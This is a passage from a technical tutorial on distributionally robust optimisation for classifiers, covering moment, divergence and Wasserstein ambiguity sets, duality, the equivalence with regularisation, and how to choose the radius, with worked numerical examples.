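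$$(\mathbb{E}_P[Z] - \hat\mu)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} (\mathbb{E}_P[Z] - \hat\mu) \leq \gamma_1, \qquad \mathbb{E}_P\left[(Z - \hat\mu)(Z - \hat\mu)^\top\right] \preceq \gamma_2 \hat\Sigma$$

The first condition limits the error in the mean, much as the 2002 repair of the MPM did. The second limits the spread around μ̂ in every direction to γ₂ times the estimated variance. Delage and Ye showed how to choose γ₁ and γ₂ so that the set contains the true distribution with any desired confidence. In the five-point example, setting γ₁ = 0.1 and γ₂ = 1.2 lets the adversary lower the mean to 2.55, and the worst-case error rises from 18.2% to 25%.

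The usual objection to moment sets is that very different distributions can have the same moments, so the set includes distributions that the data plainly contradict, however much data the designer has. With a million examples spread evenly over the same five distances, the worst-case error at fixed moments would still be 18.2%, even though none of the examples was near the boundary.

The bound can also get worse when a correctly classified point moves farther from the boundary. Suppose the farthest point were at distance 50 instead of 5. The classifier would do no worse on any point, but the mean would rise to 12 and the variance to 362, so the worst-case error would jump from 18.2% to 72%. The mean and variance don't show which side of the mean the extra spread is on, so the adversary can use it to reach the boundary. The transport adversary's worst-case error would stay at 30%.

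One reply is to add information about shape. If the designer knows that the distances are symmetric around their mean, any mass at 0 needs an equal mass at 6, and the worst-case error falls from 18.2% to 11.1%, but this helps only if the symmetry is real. Fixing higher moments would also exclude many of the odd distributions, but it generally makes the problem NP-hard. Still, moment sets need only summary statistics and sometimes scale well to many features.

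### Reweighting the sample

A *φ-divergence* measures how far one distribution reweights another. Let the reference distribution P̂ put probability p̂ᵢ on the i-th observed point, usually 1/N for each of N examples. The adversary chooses new probabilities pᵢ that add up to 1 and satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^N \hat{p}_i\, \varphi\!\left(\frac{p_i}{\hat{p}_i}\right) \leq r$$

Here r is the radius and φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0, so the divergence is zero when the weights are unchanged. The Kullback-Leibler divergence has φ(s) = s log s − s + 1, and the chi-square divergence has φ(s) = (s − 1)². Doubling the weight of one of the five points to 0.4 and cutting the others to 0.15 each requires a chi-square radius of at least 0.25.

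Ben-Tal, den Hertog and co-authors introduced these sets into DRO in 2013. Kuhn and colleagues' explanation for the move is that moment sets always include implausible distributions. A set around the sample can shrink as the data accumulate, and at radius zero the problem is ordinary empirical risk minimisation. Wang, Glynn and Ye proposed a version with a direct statistical meaning, which contains every distribution under which the observed data are sufficiently likely. The computation is also simple, because for a fixed classifier the adversary solves a finite convex program, choosing N weights to maximise a linear function under a convex constraint.

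Reweighting suits shifts in the mixture of cases. In the earlier hospital example, the share of scans from the second machine rose from 5% to 50%, which is a reweighting with a chi-square divergence of about 4.3. However, an adversary with that radius who may reweight individual scans will directly raise the weight of the misclassified ones, and can push the error to 41% instead of 16%. The designer should let the adversary reweight the two machines, rather than individual scans, to guard against the shift that happened.

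The main objection is that reweighting a sample never creates a new example. If the inputs are continuous, a future example will almost never coincide with a training example, so the true distribution is outside the set at every radius, which is why the five-point example gives 0%.

If the data have only a few possible values, such as answers to a short questionnaire, the sample may already contain all of them. Otherwise the designer can replace the raw sample with a continuous reference distribution, such as a fitted Gaussian, but this brings back an assumption about the distribution's shape that the minimax approach was supposed to avoid.

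Some divergences also allow new points, although Ben-Tal and co-authors excluded them by definition. One is *total variation*, with φ(s) = ½|s − 1|, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If new points are allowed, a total variation radius of 0.1 lets the adversary put 10% of the mass on the boundary. But Kuhn and colleagues point out that the divergence depends only on how much mass leaves the observed points, not on where it goes. The worst-case error would therefore be 10% even if every observed point were 1,000 units from the boundary.

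### Moving mass at a cost

A *transport cost* c(z, ẑ) is the price of moving one unit of probability from ẑ to z, and staying put is free. If P̂ and P are two piles of sand, a transport plan specifies how much sand goes from each place in P̂ to each place in P. Formally, a plan π is a joint distribution of a starting point Ẑ, which follows P̂, and a destination Z, which follows P. The distance between the piles is the average cost of the cheapest plan, and the ambiguity set contains everything within a budget ε:

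$$\mathrm{OT}_c(P, \hat{P}) = \inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[c(Z, \hat{Z})], \qquad \mathcal{P} = \{P : \mathrm{OT}_c(P, \hat{P}) \leq \varepsilon\}$$

If the cost is the distance moved raised to the power p, the p-th root of OT is the *p-Wasserstein distance*. The average budget of 0.4 in the example corresponds to p = 1. As p grows, long moves count for more relative to short ones, and in the limit only the longest move counts. A radius of 1 then means no point may move by more than 1, which is the constraint on the attacker in adversarial training.

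For classification, the cost has to cover labels as well as inputs, for example by adding a fixed penalty for each label change. In the five-point example, this penalty is infinite. If changing a label cost the same as moving a point by 1.5, the adversary would still move the nearest point to the boundary, but would use the remaining budget to change labels, and the worst-case error would rise from 30% to 33%.

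Pflug and Wozabal first studied Wasserstein sets in 2007, for investment portfolios with finitely many possible outcomes. Later researchers allowed continuous outcomes, but the resulting problems were non-convex and hard to solve. In 2018, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, and separately Zhao and Guan, made Wasserstein sets practical by proving that many of these problems are equivalent to finite convex programs.

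Wasserstein balls are appealing because they can contain distributions that include points not in the sample, even continuous distributions. Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, add that a Wasserstein ball around a finite sample can be guaranteed to contain the true distribution. A φ-divergence ball around a sample of continuous data can't have this guarantee.

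### The duality formula

The adversary must search over infinitely many distributions, but a duality formula reduces this to a search over one number. The derivation needs only the idea of a Lagrange multiplier.

Write V(ε) for the highest expected loss that the adversary can cause with budget ε. Choosing a distribution and then the cheapest way to reach it amounts to choosing a transport plan, so

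$$V(\varepsilon) = \sup_\pi\ \left\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\ell(Z)] : \mathbb{E}_\pi[c(Z, \hat{Z})] \leq \varepsilon\right\}$$

where every plan starts from P̂. Now set a price λ ≥ 0 per unit of transport. A plan within the budget has some unspent amount, possibly zero, and adding λ times that amount to its expected loss can't lower the total:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\ell(Z)] \leq \lambda\varepsilon + \mathbb{E}_\pi[\ell(Z) - \lambda c(Z, \hat{Z})]$$

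Wherever the plan sends the mass that starts at ẑ, the expression in the last brackets can't exceed its highest value over all destinations z. For every λ ≥ 0, therefore,

$$V(\varepsilon) \leq \lambda\varepsilon + \mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}\left[\sup_z\ \ell(z) - \lambda c(z, \hat{Z})\right]$$

It remains to find a λ that makes this an equality. V never falls as the budget grows, and it is concave because plans can be mixed. An even mixture of a plan that uses a budget of 0.2 and a plan that uses 0.6 uses 0.4, and its loss is the average of theirs. Since V is concave, for any ε > 0 there is a straight line that touches V at ε and lies on or above it everywhere else. Let λ be the slope of that line. Then V(u) − λu ≤ V(ε) − λε for every other budget u.

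This inequality describes an adversary who has no budget limit but pays λ per unit, and it says that the loss minus the payment can't exceed V(ε) − λε. Without a limit, the adversary can deal with each starting point separately and send it wherever ℓ(z) − λc(z, ẑ) is highest. The resulting net value is exactly the expectation in the upper bound. At this price, the upper bound is therefore also no larger than V(ε), which gives *strong duality*:

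$$\sup_{P:\ \mathrm{OT}_c(P, \hat{P}) \leq \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(Z)] = \inf_{\lambda \geq 0}\ \lambda\varepsilon + \mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}\left[\sup_z\ \ell(z) - \lambda c(z, \hat{Z})\right]$$

Kuhn and colleagues give a rigorous version of this argument, which they credit to Zhang, Yang and Gao. It requires a positive budget and an average loss under P̂ that isn't minus infinity. Their proof also assumes that the loss at a point is never lower than the values it approaches nearby. The 0-1 loss meets this condition if points on the boundary count as errors, which is why the example uses that convention.

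For the five points, the adversary can either leave a point at distance d alone, for a loss of 0, or move it to the boundary, for a loss of 1 minus a payment of λd. The formula becomes

$$\inf_{\lambda \geq 0}\ 0.4\lambda + 0.2\sum_{d=1}^{5} \max(0,\ 1 - \lambda d)$$

This is 40% at λ = 1, 33% at λ = 1/3, and 30% at λ = 1/2, which is the minimum and matches the direct calculation. The minimising λ is also the rate at which the error rises with the budget. At a budget of 0.4 the adversary is partway through moving the point at distance 2, so each extra 0.02 of budget adds one percentage point to the error.

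Any λ gives a valid upper bound on the worst case, though not always the tightest. Stopping the solver early can therefore overstate the worst case but not understate it, as long as the solver has computed the inner maximum correctly.

### When a computer can solve it

Shafiee and colleagues note that checking whether a distribution is in the set is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to an NP problem, even when P̂ is a finite sample. Without duality, this would hinder the obvious approach of generating candidate distributions, checking each one and keeping the worst. The check is hard because computing the distance to a continuous distribution involves minimising over infinitely many transport plans. For the 2-Wasserstein distance, Kuhn and colleagues report that the problem is already #P-hard when P̂ has two points.

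With the dual formula, the solver never has to check a candidate distribution. For each value of λ, it solves N separate maximisation problems, one per training example, and then adjusts λ. This outer search is easy because the dual objective is convex in λ, so the difficulty of the whole problem depends on the inner maximisation over z.

The inner problem becomes a finite convex program if

- the loss is the maximum of finitely many functions that are concave in the example z,
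- the transport cost is convex in the destination,
- the possible examples form a convex set.

If P̂ is also a finite sample, the dual becomes a finite convex program that standard software can solve. Training the classifier adds its parameters to the minimisation, and the combined problem stays convex if the loss is convex in those parameters and their permitted values form a convex set.

A linear classifier with the hinge loss meets all these conditions when the labels are fixed, because its margin is linear both in the input and in the weights. With the 0-1 loss, the worst-case error of a given linear classifier is easy to compute, as in the example, but finding the classifier with the lowest worst-case error isn't a convex problem.

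Neural networks usually violate the condition on the loss, because it isn't a maximum of a manageable number of concave functions of the input. Designers can still apply gradient methods to the dual, but Shafiee and colleagues warn that whether these methods work depends on the structure of the inner problem. They identify useful cases where gradient methods work even though the loss or the transport cost, but not both, is non-convex. All of these cases use linear predictions. If the inner search finds only a local maximum, the formula may understate the worst case, so it no longer gives a guarantee.

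### How much the transport cost matters

A Wasserstein set depends heavily on how the designer measures movement. With a radius of 1 in the five-point example, the worst-case error is 53% for the 1-Wasserstein distance, 40% for the 2-Wasserstein distance and 20% if no point may move by more than 1. Recording a feature in millimetres instead of centimetres also changes the set, because each move along that feature becomes ten times as long unless the designer rescales the distance. The duality theory does not determine which way of measuring movement is right.

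Shafiee and colleagues see this freedom as a way to use prior knowledge. An infinite cost forbids a move, so a hospital could use one to stop the adversary from changing a patient's recorded blood type. A high but finite cost for reaching a region keeps that region's probability low under every distribution in the set. This works well when the designer knows which changes are realistic. For image pixels or the internal features of a neural network, the choice of cost is often closer to a guess.

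Papagoudis and Boskos raise a different objection, which is that Wasserstein balls may contain "highly irrelevant distributions". They mean distributions that were very unlikely to produce the observed data and yet have a large effect on the expected loss. The adversary has a single budget for the whole space and can spend all of it near the boundary, whereas sampling error is usually spread more evenly. Their remedy is to divide the space into regions A₁, …, Aₘ and give the mass that starts in each region its own budget εₖ. For a cost of distance ρ to the power p, the dual then has one price for each region:

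$$\inf_{\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_m \geq 0}\ \sum_{k=1}^m \left(\lambda_k \varepsilon_k + \int_{A_k} \sup_z\ \left[\ell(z) - \lambda_k\, \rho(z, \hat{z})^p\right] d\hat{P}(\hat{z})\right)$$

Suppose the designer splits the five points into a near region, with the points at distances 1 and 2, and a far region with the other three. Dividing the budget of 0.4 in proportion to each region's mass gives 0.16 to the near region and 0.24 to the far one. The adversary can now move a mass of 0.16 from distance 1 and 0.08 from distance 3, so the worst-case error falls from 30% to 24%.

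In simulations, Papagoudis and Boskos found that local budgets could lead to better decisions than a single Wasserstein ball. They set the budgets by a computational search and leave finite-sample guarantees to later work. The designer also has to choose the regions in advance, and local budgets help less if the real shift is concentrated somewhere the designer didn't anticipate.

### Structured and combined sets

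Another way to exclude implausible distributions is to impose structure on them. Kharitenko, Fochesato and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure*, consider losses that depend on several independent draws from one unknown distribution. An ordinary Wasserstein ball over the joint outcomes lets the adversary make the draws dependent. In their example, there are two draws, the reference distribution puts all its mass at 0, and the loss is half the squared difference between the draws. The adversary can move each draw by an average squared distance of at most ρ. The worst expected loss is ρ if the draws must stay independent, but 2ρ if the adversary can make them always equal and opposite.

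This structure makes the ambiguity set nonconvex. Kharitenko and colleagues replace the exact problem with a sequence of convex ones whose values never increase, and prove that these values converge to the exact answer when the loss is concave. The restriction makes no difference for ordinary classification, because the loss on each example depends only on that example. It does matter for decisions that depend on several draws together, such as controlling a machine over many time steps.

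A designer can also require the distribution to satisfy several constraints at once. In the five-point example, fixing the mean and variance allows an error of 18.2%, and limiting the average movement to 0.4 allows 30%. Imposing both allows only about 13%. Moving the nearest point to the boundary lowers the mean, so the adversary has to use some of the allowed movement to shift other points outwards and restore the mean, then correct the variance as well.

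Şen, Selvi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, recommend matching each set of allowed distributions to the flaw in its data source. If measurement noise is bounded, they suggest limiting how far any point may move. If a small fraction of the records are corrupt, a total variation ball fits better, with a radius that reflects that fraction. For samples from a related but different population, they suggest a 2-Wasserstein ball whose radius reflects the size of the shift. A small hospital could then combine its few records with those of a larger hospital that has different patients, and keep only the distributions compatible with both.

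Intersecting sets makes the computation much harder. Known exact methods for Wasserstein balls consider every combination of one example from each source, so three sources with 1,000 examples each produce a billion combinations. For 2-Wasserstein balls, even deciding whether any distribution belongs to all of them is NP-hard in general. Şen and colleagues therefore compute an upper bound. They rewrite the problem as a sum of worst-case problems, one for each set, linked by functions that act as Lagrange multipliers, and then restrict those functions to a simple linear form. The bound may be too pessimistic, but is provably tighter than the bounds from two common ways of merging the sources into a single set.

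They also trained classifiers on noisy moments and histograms. Their method came roughly twice as close to the best achievable performance as training with any one set alone. However, combining sets can lower the confidence that they all contain the true distribution, and a tighter bound can hide this. If each of three sets contains the true distribution with 95% probability, the probability that all three do may be as low as 85%, so each set has to be larger to keep overall confidence at 95%.

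## How large should the set be, and why does it act as regularisation?

Training a linear classifier against a Wasserstein ball often gives the same result as penalising large weights, a much older technique. The penalty is proportional to the radius, so the radius determines how strongly the classifier is regularised.

### From a worst case to a penalty

A classifier with score wᵀx + b has hinge loss max(0, 1 − m), where m is the margin. The adversary can't change labels but can move inputs by an average distance of at most ε. The distributions it can produce form the 1-Wasserstein ball of radius ε.

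Moving an input by a vector v changes its score by wᵀv. The *dual norm* ‖w‖\* is the largest value of wᵀv over all v of length 1. A move of length t therefore lowers the margin by at most t‖w‖\*, and the hinge loss can't rise by more than that. If the moves have average length at most ε, the average loss rises by at most ε‖w‖\*.

The adversary can get as close to this limit as it likes. If some example has a margin of 1 or less, its loss rises at the full rate from the start, so the adversary spends the whole budget there. If every margin is above 1, the adversary takes a tiny fraction η of the mass at one example and moves it a distance of ε/η. The start of the trip is wasted, because the loss stays at zero until the margin falls to 1, but this waste is only η(m − 1) and vanishes as η shrinks. So

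$$\sup_{P:\ W_1(P, \hat{P}) \leq \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_P[\text{hinge loss}] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \max(0,\ 1 - m_i) + \varepsilon\|w\|_*$$

Strong duality gives the same answer. If the penalty λ per unit of distance is below ‖w‖\*, the adversary can increase the loss net of the penalty without limit by moving points farther. If λ is at least ‖w‖\*, no move increases it, so the smallest such value, ‖w‖\*, is optimal.

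With weights (3, 4) and ordinary Euclidean distance, the dual norm is 5, so a radius of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss. If distance means the largest absolute change in any single feature, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, and the penalty is 0.7. This penalty tends to set some weights to exactly zero. If distance means the sum of the absolute changes, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight, and the penalty is 0.4.

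The result is essentially a support vector machine. The textbook version penalises the squared length of the weights, but any nonzero solution to it also minimises the unsquared version for a suitable penalty strength.

*Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) covers other convex losses by writing each loss as the upper envelope of straight lines. Each line has a constant slope, so the argument above applies, and the penalty is ε‖w‖\* times the steepest slope. The steepest slope of the logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) is 1, so it has the same penalty as the hinge loss.

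In 2015, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and co-authors proposed distributionally robust logistic regression, in a version where the adversary can change labels as well as move inputs. Suppose changing a label uses as much of the adversary's budget as moving an input by 2 units. Flipping an example's label raises its logistic loss by exactly its margin m, while using the same budget to move inputs raises the loss by at most 2‖w‖\*. Flipping is therefore the better use of the budget only for correctly classified examples more than 2 units from the boundary. If there are no such examples, the worst-case loss still equals the penalised loss; otherwise it is higher.

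### A shared budget or a limit on each point

Now suppose that the adversary may move every point by up to ε, as in adversarial training. Each margin falls by ε‖w‖\*, so the penalty goes inside the loss:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \max(0,\ 1 - m_i + \varepsilon\|w\|_*)$$

With the same weights and radius, a margin of 2 drops to 1.5 and the loss stays at 0, while a margin of 0.5 drops to 0 and the loss rises from 0.5 to 1. For a dataset of these two examples, the average loss is 0.25 without an adversary, 0.5 with a limit on each point and 0.75 with a shared budget. The shared budget gives the highest loss because the adversary can use all of it on the second example, where any reduction in margin increases the loss.

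Before Wasserstein sets were in common use, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, studied an adversary that moves whole training points, subject to a limit c on the total distance. They proved that if no hyperplane separates the classes, the worst total hinge loss is the ordinary total plus c‖w‖\*. Every hyperplane then misclassifies at least one point, and the adversary can add the full c‖w‖\* by moving that point. On separable data the equality can fail, because every margin may be too large for a move of length c to raise the loss. The Wasserstein adversary avoids this problem because it can move a small fraction of a point's mass far enough to raise the loss.

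The same penalty appears if the adversary may move only one point, by up to c, because under the hinge loss the adversary gains nothing by splitting that movement among several points.

Xu and colleagues criticised earlier robust classifiers as too conservative because they let every point make its worst move at once. Whether this is too conservative depends on what is held fixed. Letting all the points move by c is harsher than letting only one do so. But for the same average distance, a limit on each point is less harsh than a limit on the average alone, as the two-example case shows.

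Xu and colleagues also offered an explanation of why regularisation helps on new data, which treats the test sample as a perturbed copy of the training sample. If turning one into the other takes a total movement of at most c, the penalty bounds the rise in hinge loss, however many classifiers the designer considered and whether or not the examples are independent. They used this idea to prove that support vector machines are consistent, meaning that they approach the best achievable error as data accumulate. They concluded that robustness is the reason these machines generalise well.

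That conclusion goes too far, because a new proof of a known fact doesn't disprove the older explanation that the penalty limits the classifier's complexity. Also, with many features, two samples from the same distribution are far apart, so for this argument to hold, c may have to be much larger than the penalties people use.

The robust view is more convincing as practical guidance. People often rescale features to have the same variance before training. Xu and colleagues point out that this amounts to assuming larger noise in the features that vary more, and a designer can check that assumption against what is known about the measurements.

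### Penalties on gradients and variance

A 1-Wasserstein adversary can exploit the steepest part of the loss wherever it is, by moving a little mass a long way. For p-Wasserstein balls with p above 1, long moves are expensive. At a small radius the adversary makes short moves instead, mostly where the loss is already steep. For smooth losses that don't grow too fast, Kuhn and colleagues give the approximation

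$$\sup_{P:\ W_p(P, \hat{P}) \leq \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(Z)] \approx \mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}[\ell(Z)] + \varepsilon\left(\mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}\left[\|\nabla \ell(Z)\|_*^q\right]\right)^{1/q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

where the gradient is with respect to the input. For p = 2 the penalty is the root mean square size of the gradient.

Suppose a classifier has weights (3, 4), ε is 0.1, and two examples have margins 2 and 0. The logistic loss has slopes of size 0.12 and 0.5 at those margins, so its gradients with respect to the inputs have sizes of about 0.6 and 2.5. To first order, the 2-Wasserstein penalty is ε times the root mean square of those sizes, or about 0.18. The 1-Wasserstein penalty is ε times the norm of the weights, which is 0.5 regardless of the margins.

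The approximation leaves out curvature. Shafiee and colleagues proved an upper bound that adds terms for higher derivatives. For p = 2 the extra term is ε²/2 times the fastest rate at which the gradient can change, and here that term comes to 0.03. Because the logistic loss is convex, the gradient term of 0.18 is never more than the worst-case rise, so the true rise is between 0.18 and 0.21.

Reweighting adversaries produce a different penalty, based on the variance of the loss across examples. For a chi-square ball of radius r,

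$$\sup_{P:\ \chi^2(P, \hat{P}) \leq r} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(Z)] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}[\ell(Z)] + \sqrt{r \operatorname{Var}_{\hat{P}}[\ell(Z)]}$$

with equality as long as the adversary's best plan doesn't call for negative weights. This is where the 41% in the hospital example came from. The classifier's error was 3.4% and the radius 4.3, so the worst case is 0.034 + √(4.3 × 0.034 × 0.966) = 0.41. For small radii, most smooth φ-divergences give the same penalty up to a constant.

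Penalising the variance directly can make training NP-hard even when the loss is convex. Because of this equivalence, designers can instead solve the worst-case problem, which stays convex.

### When the penalty is only an upper bound

The 1-Wasserstein equality requires a loss that is convex in the input and inputs that can take any value, but real inputs are often bounded. Suppose a single feature lies between 0 and 1, the score is 5x − 2.5, all positive examples are at 1 and all negative ones are at 0. The hinge loss is zero, and the formula with ε = 0.1 gives a worst case of 0.5. But the adversary can move each example by at most 1 unit, which raises that example's loss to 3.5. With ε = 0.1, it can move only a tenth of the mass that far, so the true worst case is 0.35.

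Neural networks usually violate the convexity condition. What remains is the bound

$$\sup_{P:\ W_1(P, \hat{P}) \leq \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(Z)] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}[\ell(Z)] + \varepsilon \operatorname{lip}(\ell)$$

where lip(ℓ) is the *Lipschitz constant*, the steepest rate at which the loss can change anywhere. Computing it is NP-hard even for some simple convex functions. For deep networks, people usually estimate it layer by layer.

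Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, objects that Lipschitz bounds are often conservative and that the gradient approximation isn't an upper bound. Chu starts with the largest rise in loss that a move of length t can cause at any training example, treated as a function of t. The certificate is the value at ε of the lowest concave curve that stays on or above this function. Concavity matters because the adversary may mix short and long moves, and the average of a concave function over those moves can't exceed its value at their average length.

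The method works even for the 0-1 loss, whose Lipschitz constant is infinite. In the earlier five-point example, with distances of 1 to 5 from the boundary, the largest rise in loss is 0 for moves shorter than 1 and 1 for longer ones. The lowest concave curve above this step function equals the distance moved, t, up to t = 1. At an average budget of 0.4, the certificate is therefore 40%. The true worst case is 30%, and Chu's corresponding lower bound is 18%. For neural networks, Chu computes a looser version of the upper bound one layer at a time. It was still tighter than the Lipschitz bound in regression experiments.

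### Four ways to set the radius

| Method | Radius with n examples and d features | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the true distribution | About n^(−1/d) for d > 2 | The worst-case loss bounds the true risk of every classifier, with a chosen probability |
| Cover only what linear classifiers can detect | About n^(−1/2) | The same bound, for linear classifiers only |
| Profile inference | About n^(−1/2) | The best parameters are optimal for some distribution in the ball, with roughly the chosen probability in large samples |
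| Cross-validation | Whatever does best on held-out data | No coverage of the true distribution |

The most direct method is to make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with, say, 95% probability. The worst-case loss over the ball is then an upper bound on the true risk with the same confidence, however the designer picked the classifier.

In high dimensions, the necessary radius shrinks slowly as the number of examples grows. Kuhn and colleagues report that for light-tailed distributions in d > 2 dimensions, it shrinks like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of examples, and that this rate is essentially the best possible. Halving the radius therefore takes 2ᵈ times as much data, which is about 1,000 times as much with 10 features. Leaving constants aside, for the sonar data set, which has 60 features, going from 200 examples to a million would reduce the radius by only 13%.

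A radius that covers the truth does give a second guarantee, about how the trained classifier compares with the best one available. Zeng and Lam (2021), in *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, have a very short proof. Let f be the DRO classifier and f\* the one with the lowest true risk. If the true distribution is in the set, then

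$$\text{true risk of } f \leq \text{worst-case risk of } f \leq \text{worst-case risk of } f^*$$

The second step holds because f was chosen to minimise the worst-case risk. The excess risk of f is therefore at most the worst-case risk of f\* minus its true risk. With a 1-Wasserstein ball and the hinge loss, every distribution in the ball is within 2ε of the true one, so the excess is at most 2ε‖w\*‖\*, where w\* is the weight vector of f\*.

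The size of the family of classifiers doesn't appear in this bound. Empirical risk minimisation has no such guarantee, because it could select any classifier in the family, so the usual proofs have to bound the errors of all of them at once.

Because ε shrinks like n^(−1/d), the bound is of little use for data with many features. Zeng and Lam also apply it to a ball based on *maximum mean discrepancy*, the distance between two distributions' mean feature vectors under a kernel. The estimation error is then about n^(−1/2) in any dimension, as with the kernel means in the MPM. But the kernel has to be able to represent the loss of the best classifier, and the designer can't check whether it does.

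### Smaller radii

Most designers don't need the set to contain the true distribution. A linear classifier depends on each input x only through the single number wᵀx, so most differences between the sample and the true distribution can't affect its risk. Kuhn and colleagues credit *Regularization via Mass Transportation* and later work by Wu and co-authors with using this fact to get a radius of order n^(−1/2). A ball of that radius may not contain the true distribution, but the worst-case loss over the ball still bounds the true risk of every linear classifier.

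*Robust Wasserstein profile inference*, by Jose Blanchet and co-authors, instead bases the radius on a *profile function*, which measures how far the sample has to move before given candidate parameters become optimal. The designer picks a radius that exceeds this distance for the true best parameters with 95% probability.

For example, suppose we are estimating a mean. Under squared error, the best estimate is the mean of the distribution. The smallest change to the sample that makes the true mean optimal is to shift every point by the error in the sample mean. With 100 observations and a standard deviation of 1, that error is below 0.2 in 95% of samples, so the radius is 0.2. With 60 uncorrelated features and 10,000 examples, the typical error is √(60/10,000) ≈ 0.08, compared with 0.86 from the n^(−1/60) rate. Profile inference gives a confidence region for the best parameters, but it does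 not directly bound the risk.

φ-divergence balls have a similar calibration. If the chi-square radius is 3.84/n, the variance penalty for a fixed classifier is 1.96 standard errors of its average loss. The worst-case loss is then just the upper end of an ordinary 95% confidence interval.

Blanchet and Shapiro showed in 2023 that n^(−1/2) is usually the critical rate for the radius. If the radius shrinks faster, DRO behaves like empirical risk minimisation in large samples. At this rate, the penalty's effect is about as large as the sampling noise, and if the radius shrinks more slowly, the penalty dominates.

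Choosing the radius by cross-validation often works well, and it is the obvious method if the only aim is accuracy on more data of the same kind. But cross-validation may well select a radius near zero even if the designer is worried about a new scanner or an attacker, because neither affects the held-out data.

### Setting the radius without knowing the noise

In linear regression, the best penalty usually depends on how noisy the outcomes are, which the designer doesn't know. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) shows that p-Wasserstein DRO avoids this dependence for every p from 2 to infinity. For p below 2, the worst-case error is infinite, because squared error grows faster than the p-th power of the distance a data point moves.

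Write rᵢ for the absolute prediction error on example i and β for the weights. The worst-case losses at the two extremes are

$$p = 2:\ \left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_i r_i^2} + \varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\right)^2 \qquad\quad p = \infty:\ \tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_i \left(r_i + \varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\right)^2$$

Here too, a shared budget puts the penalty outside the average, and a limit on each point puts it inside. With errors of 0 and 2 and a penalty of 0.5, the average squared loss rises from 2 to 3.66 under a shared budget (p = 2) and to 3.25 under a limit on each point (p = ∞). For p between 2 and ∞, the adversary can divide the movement unevenly, but less freely than at p = 2.

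The smallest radius that the theory allows doesn't depend on the scale of the noise, because it is a ratio with the noise in both the numerator and the denominator. With a suitable radius, the squared prediction error at the training inputs shrinks like n^(−1/2), or like 1/n if only a few features matter and the features aren't too strongly related. These bounds assume that the true relationship is linear and, unlike a bound on the true risk, don't cover new inputs.

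### When the radius should not shrink

So far the radius has been an allowance for sampling error, so it should shrink to zero as data accumulate. When the radius instead represents what an attacker can do, it has to stay fixed, because collecting more data doesn't make the attacker weaker. The statistical question is then whether the worst-case loss on the sample is close to the worst-case loss on the true distribution.

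Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, proved a limit on how much the lowest worst-case loss on the true distribution can exceed the one on the sample. The result holds for bounded losses that don't change too quickly with the input. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the probability that the excess is more than 2Dₙ + t is at most exp(−2nt²), where n is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, t is 0.012.

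The other term, Dₙ, measures the complexity of the family of classifiers, and for a large neural network it may be far bigger than 0.012. The theorem also applies to the exact optimum, which neural network training isn't guaranteed to find. The theorem's main advance is that it covers adversarial training methods that earlier guarantees didn't, in which the adversary can exceed the distance limit with a penalty, or reweight the perturbed examples as well as move them.

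A bound of this type may be much larger than the typical error. Central limit theorems describe the typical error, and Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, proved two for the lowest achievable adversarial risk. One shows that the risk computed from a sample has an approximately Gaussian distribution around its own average. That average may differ from the true adversarial risk, so error bars based on this theorem could be centred in the wrong place. The other theorem is centred on the population value, but it applies to a smoothed version of the risk.

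Both theorems require a certain dual solution to be unique. Kim and Kwon proved that it is unique for two classes whose distributions have densities and occupy connected regions. They also showed that the optimal classifiers and attacks computed from samples converge to the true ones. In their setting, the designer can choose any classifier, including a randomised one, so the results describe an idealised version of adversarial training and don't provide error bars for a particular neural network.

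### Is it just regularisation under another name?

For a linear classifier with the hinge loss, fixed labels and unbounded inputs, DRO and the penalised problem have the same objective and solutions. Choosing the set size ε by cross-validation is therefore the same as choosing the penalty strength by cross-validation. If the DRO classifier beats an unpenalised one in an experiment, that shows only that regularisation helps. A fair comparison is with a regularised classifier tuned equally carefully.

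The worst case behind the equality is also unrealistic. When every margin is above 1, the adversary has to move a vanishing amount of probability mass towards infinity, which no scanner or spammer does. With realistic limits on the inputs, the same penalty protects against more than necessary.

The objection is weaker outside this special case. A limit on each point, a penalty for changing labels, and a chi-square ball all give objectives that differ from a fixed penalty on the weights. Kuhn and colleagues note that the DRO penalty generally depends on both the training data and the classifier, while classical penalties mostly depend only on the classifier. For moment sets the link to regularisation is less well understood, although the ρI that the robust MPM adds to its covariance matrices does penalise large weights. Zeng and Lam's bound on excess risk also comes directly from the minimax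 formulation.

DRO also lets us interpret the strength of the penalty in the units of the data. If a hospital knows that recalibrating a scanner shifts its readings by up to 0.1 units, it can set ε to 0.1 before seeing any scans from the recalibrated machine. Without this interpretation, it would have to tune the penalty on scans that don't yet exist.

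## Does an adversary who reweights the data produce a robust classifier?

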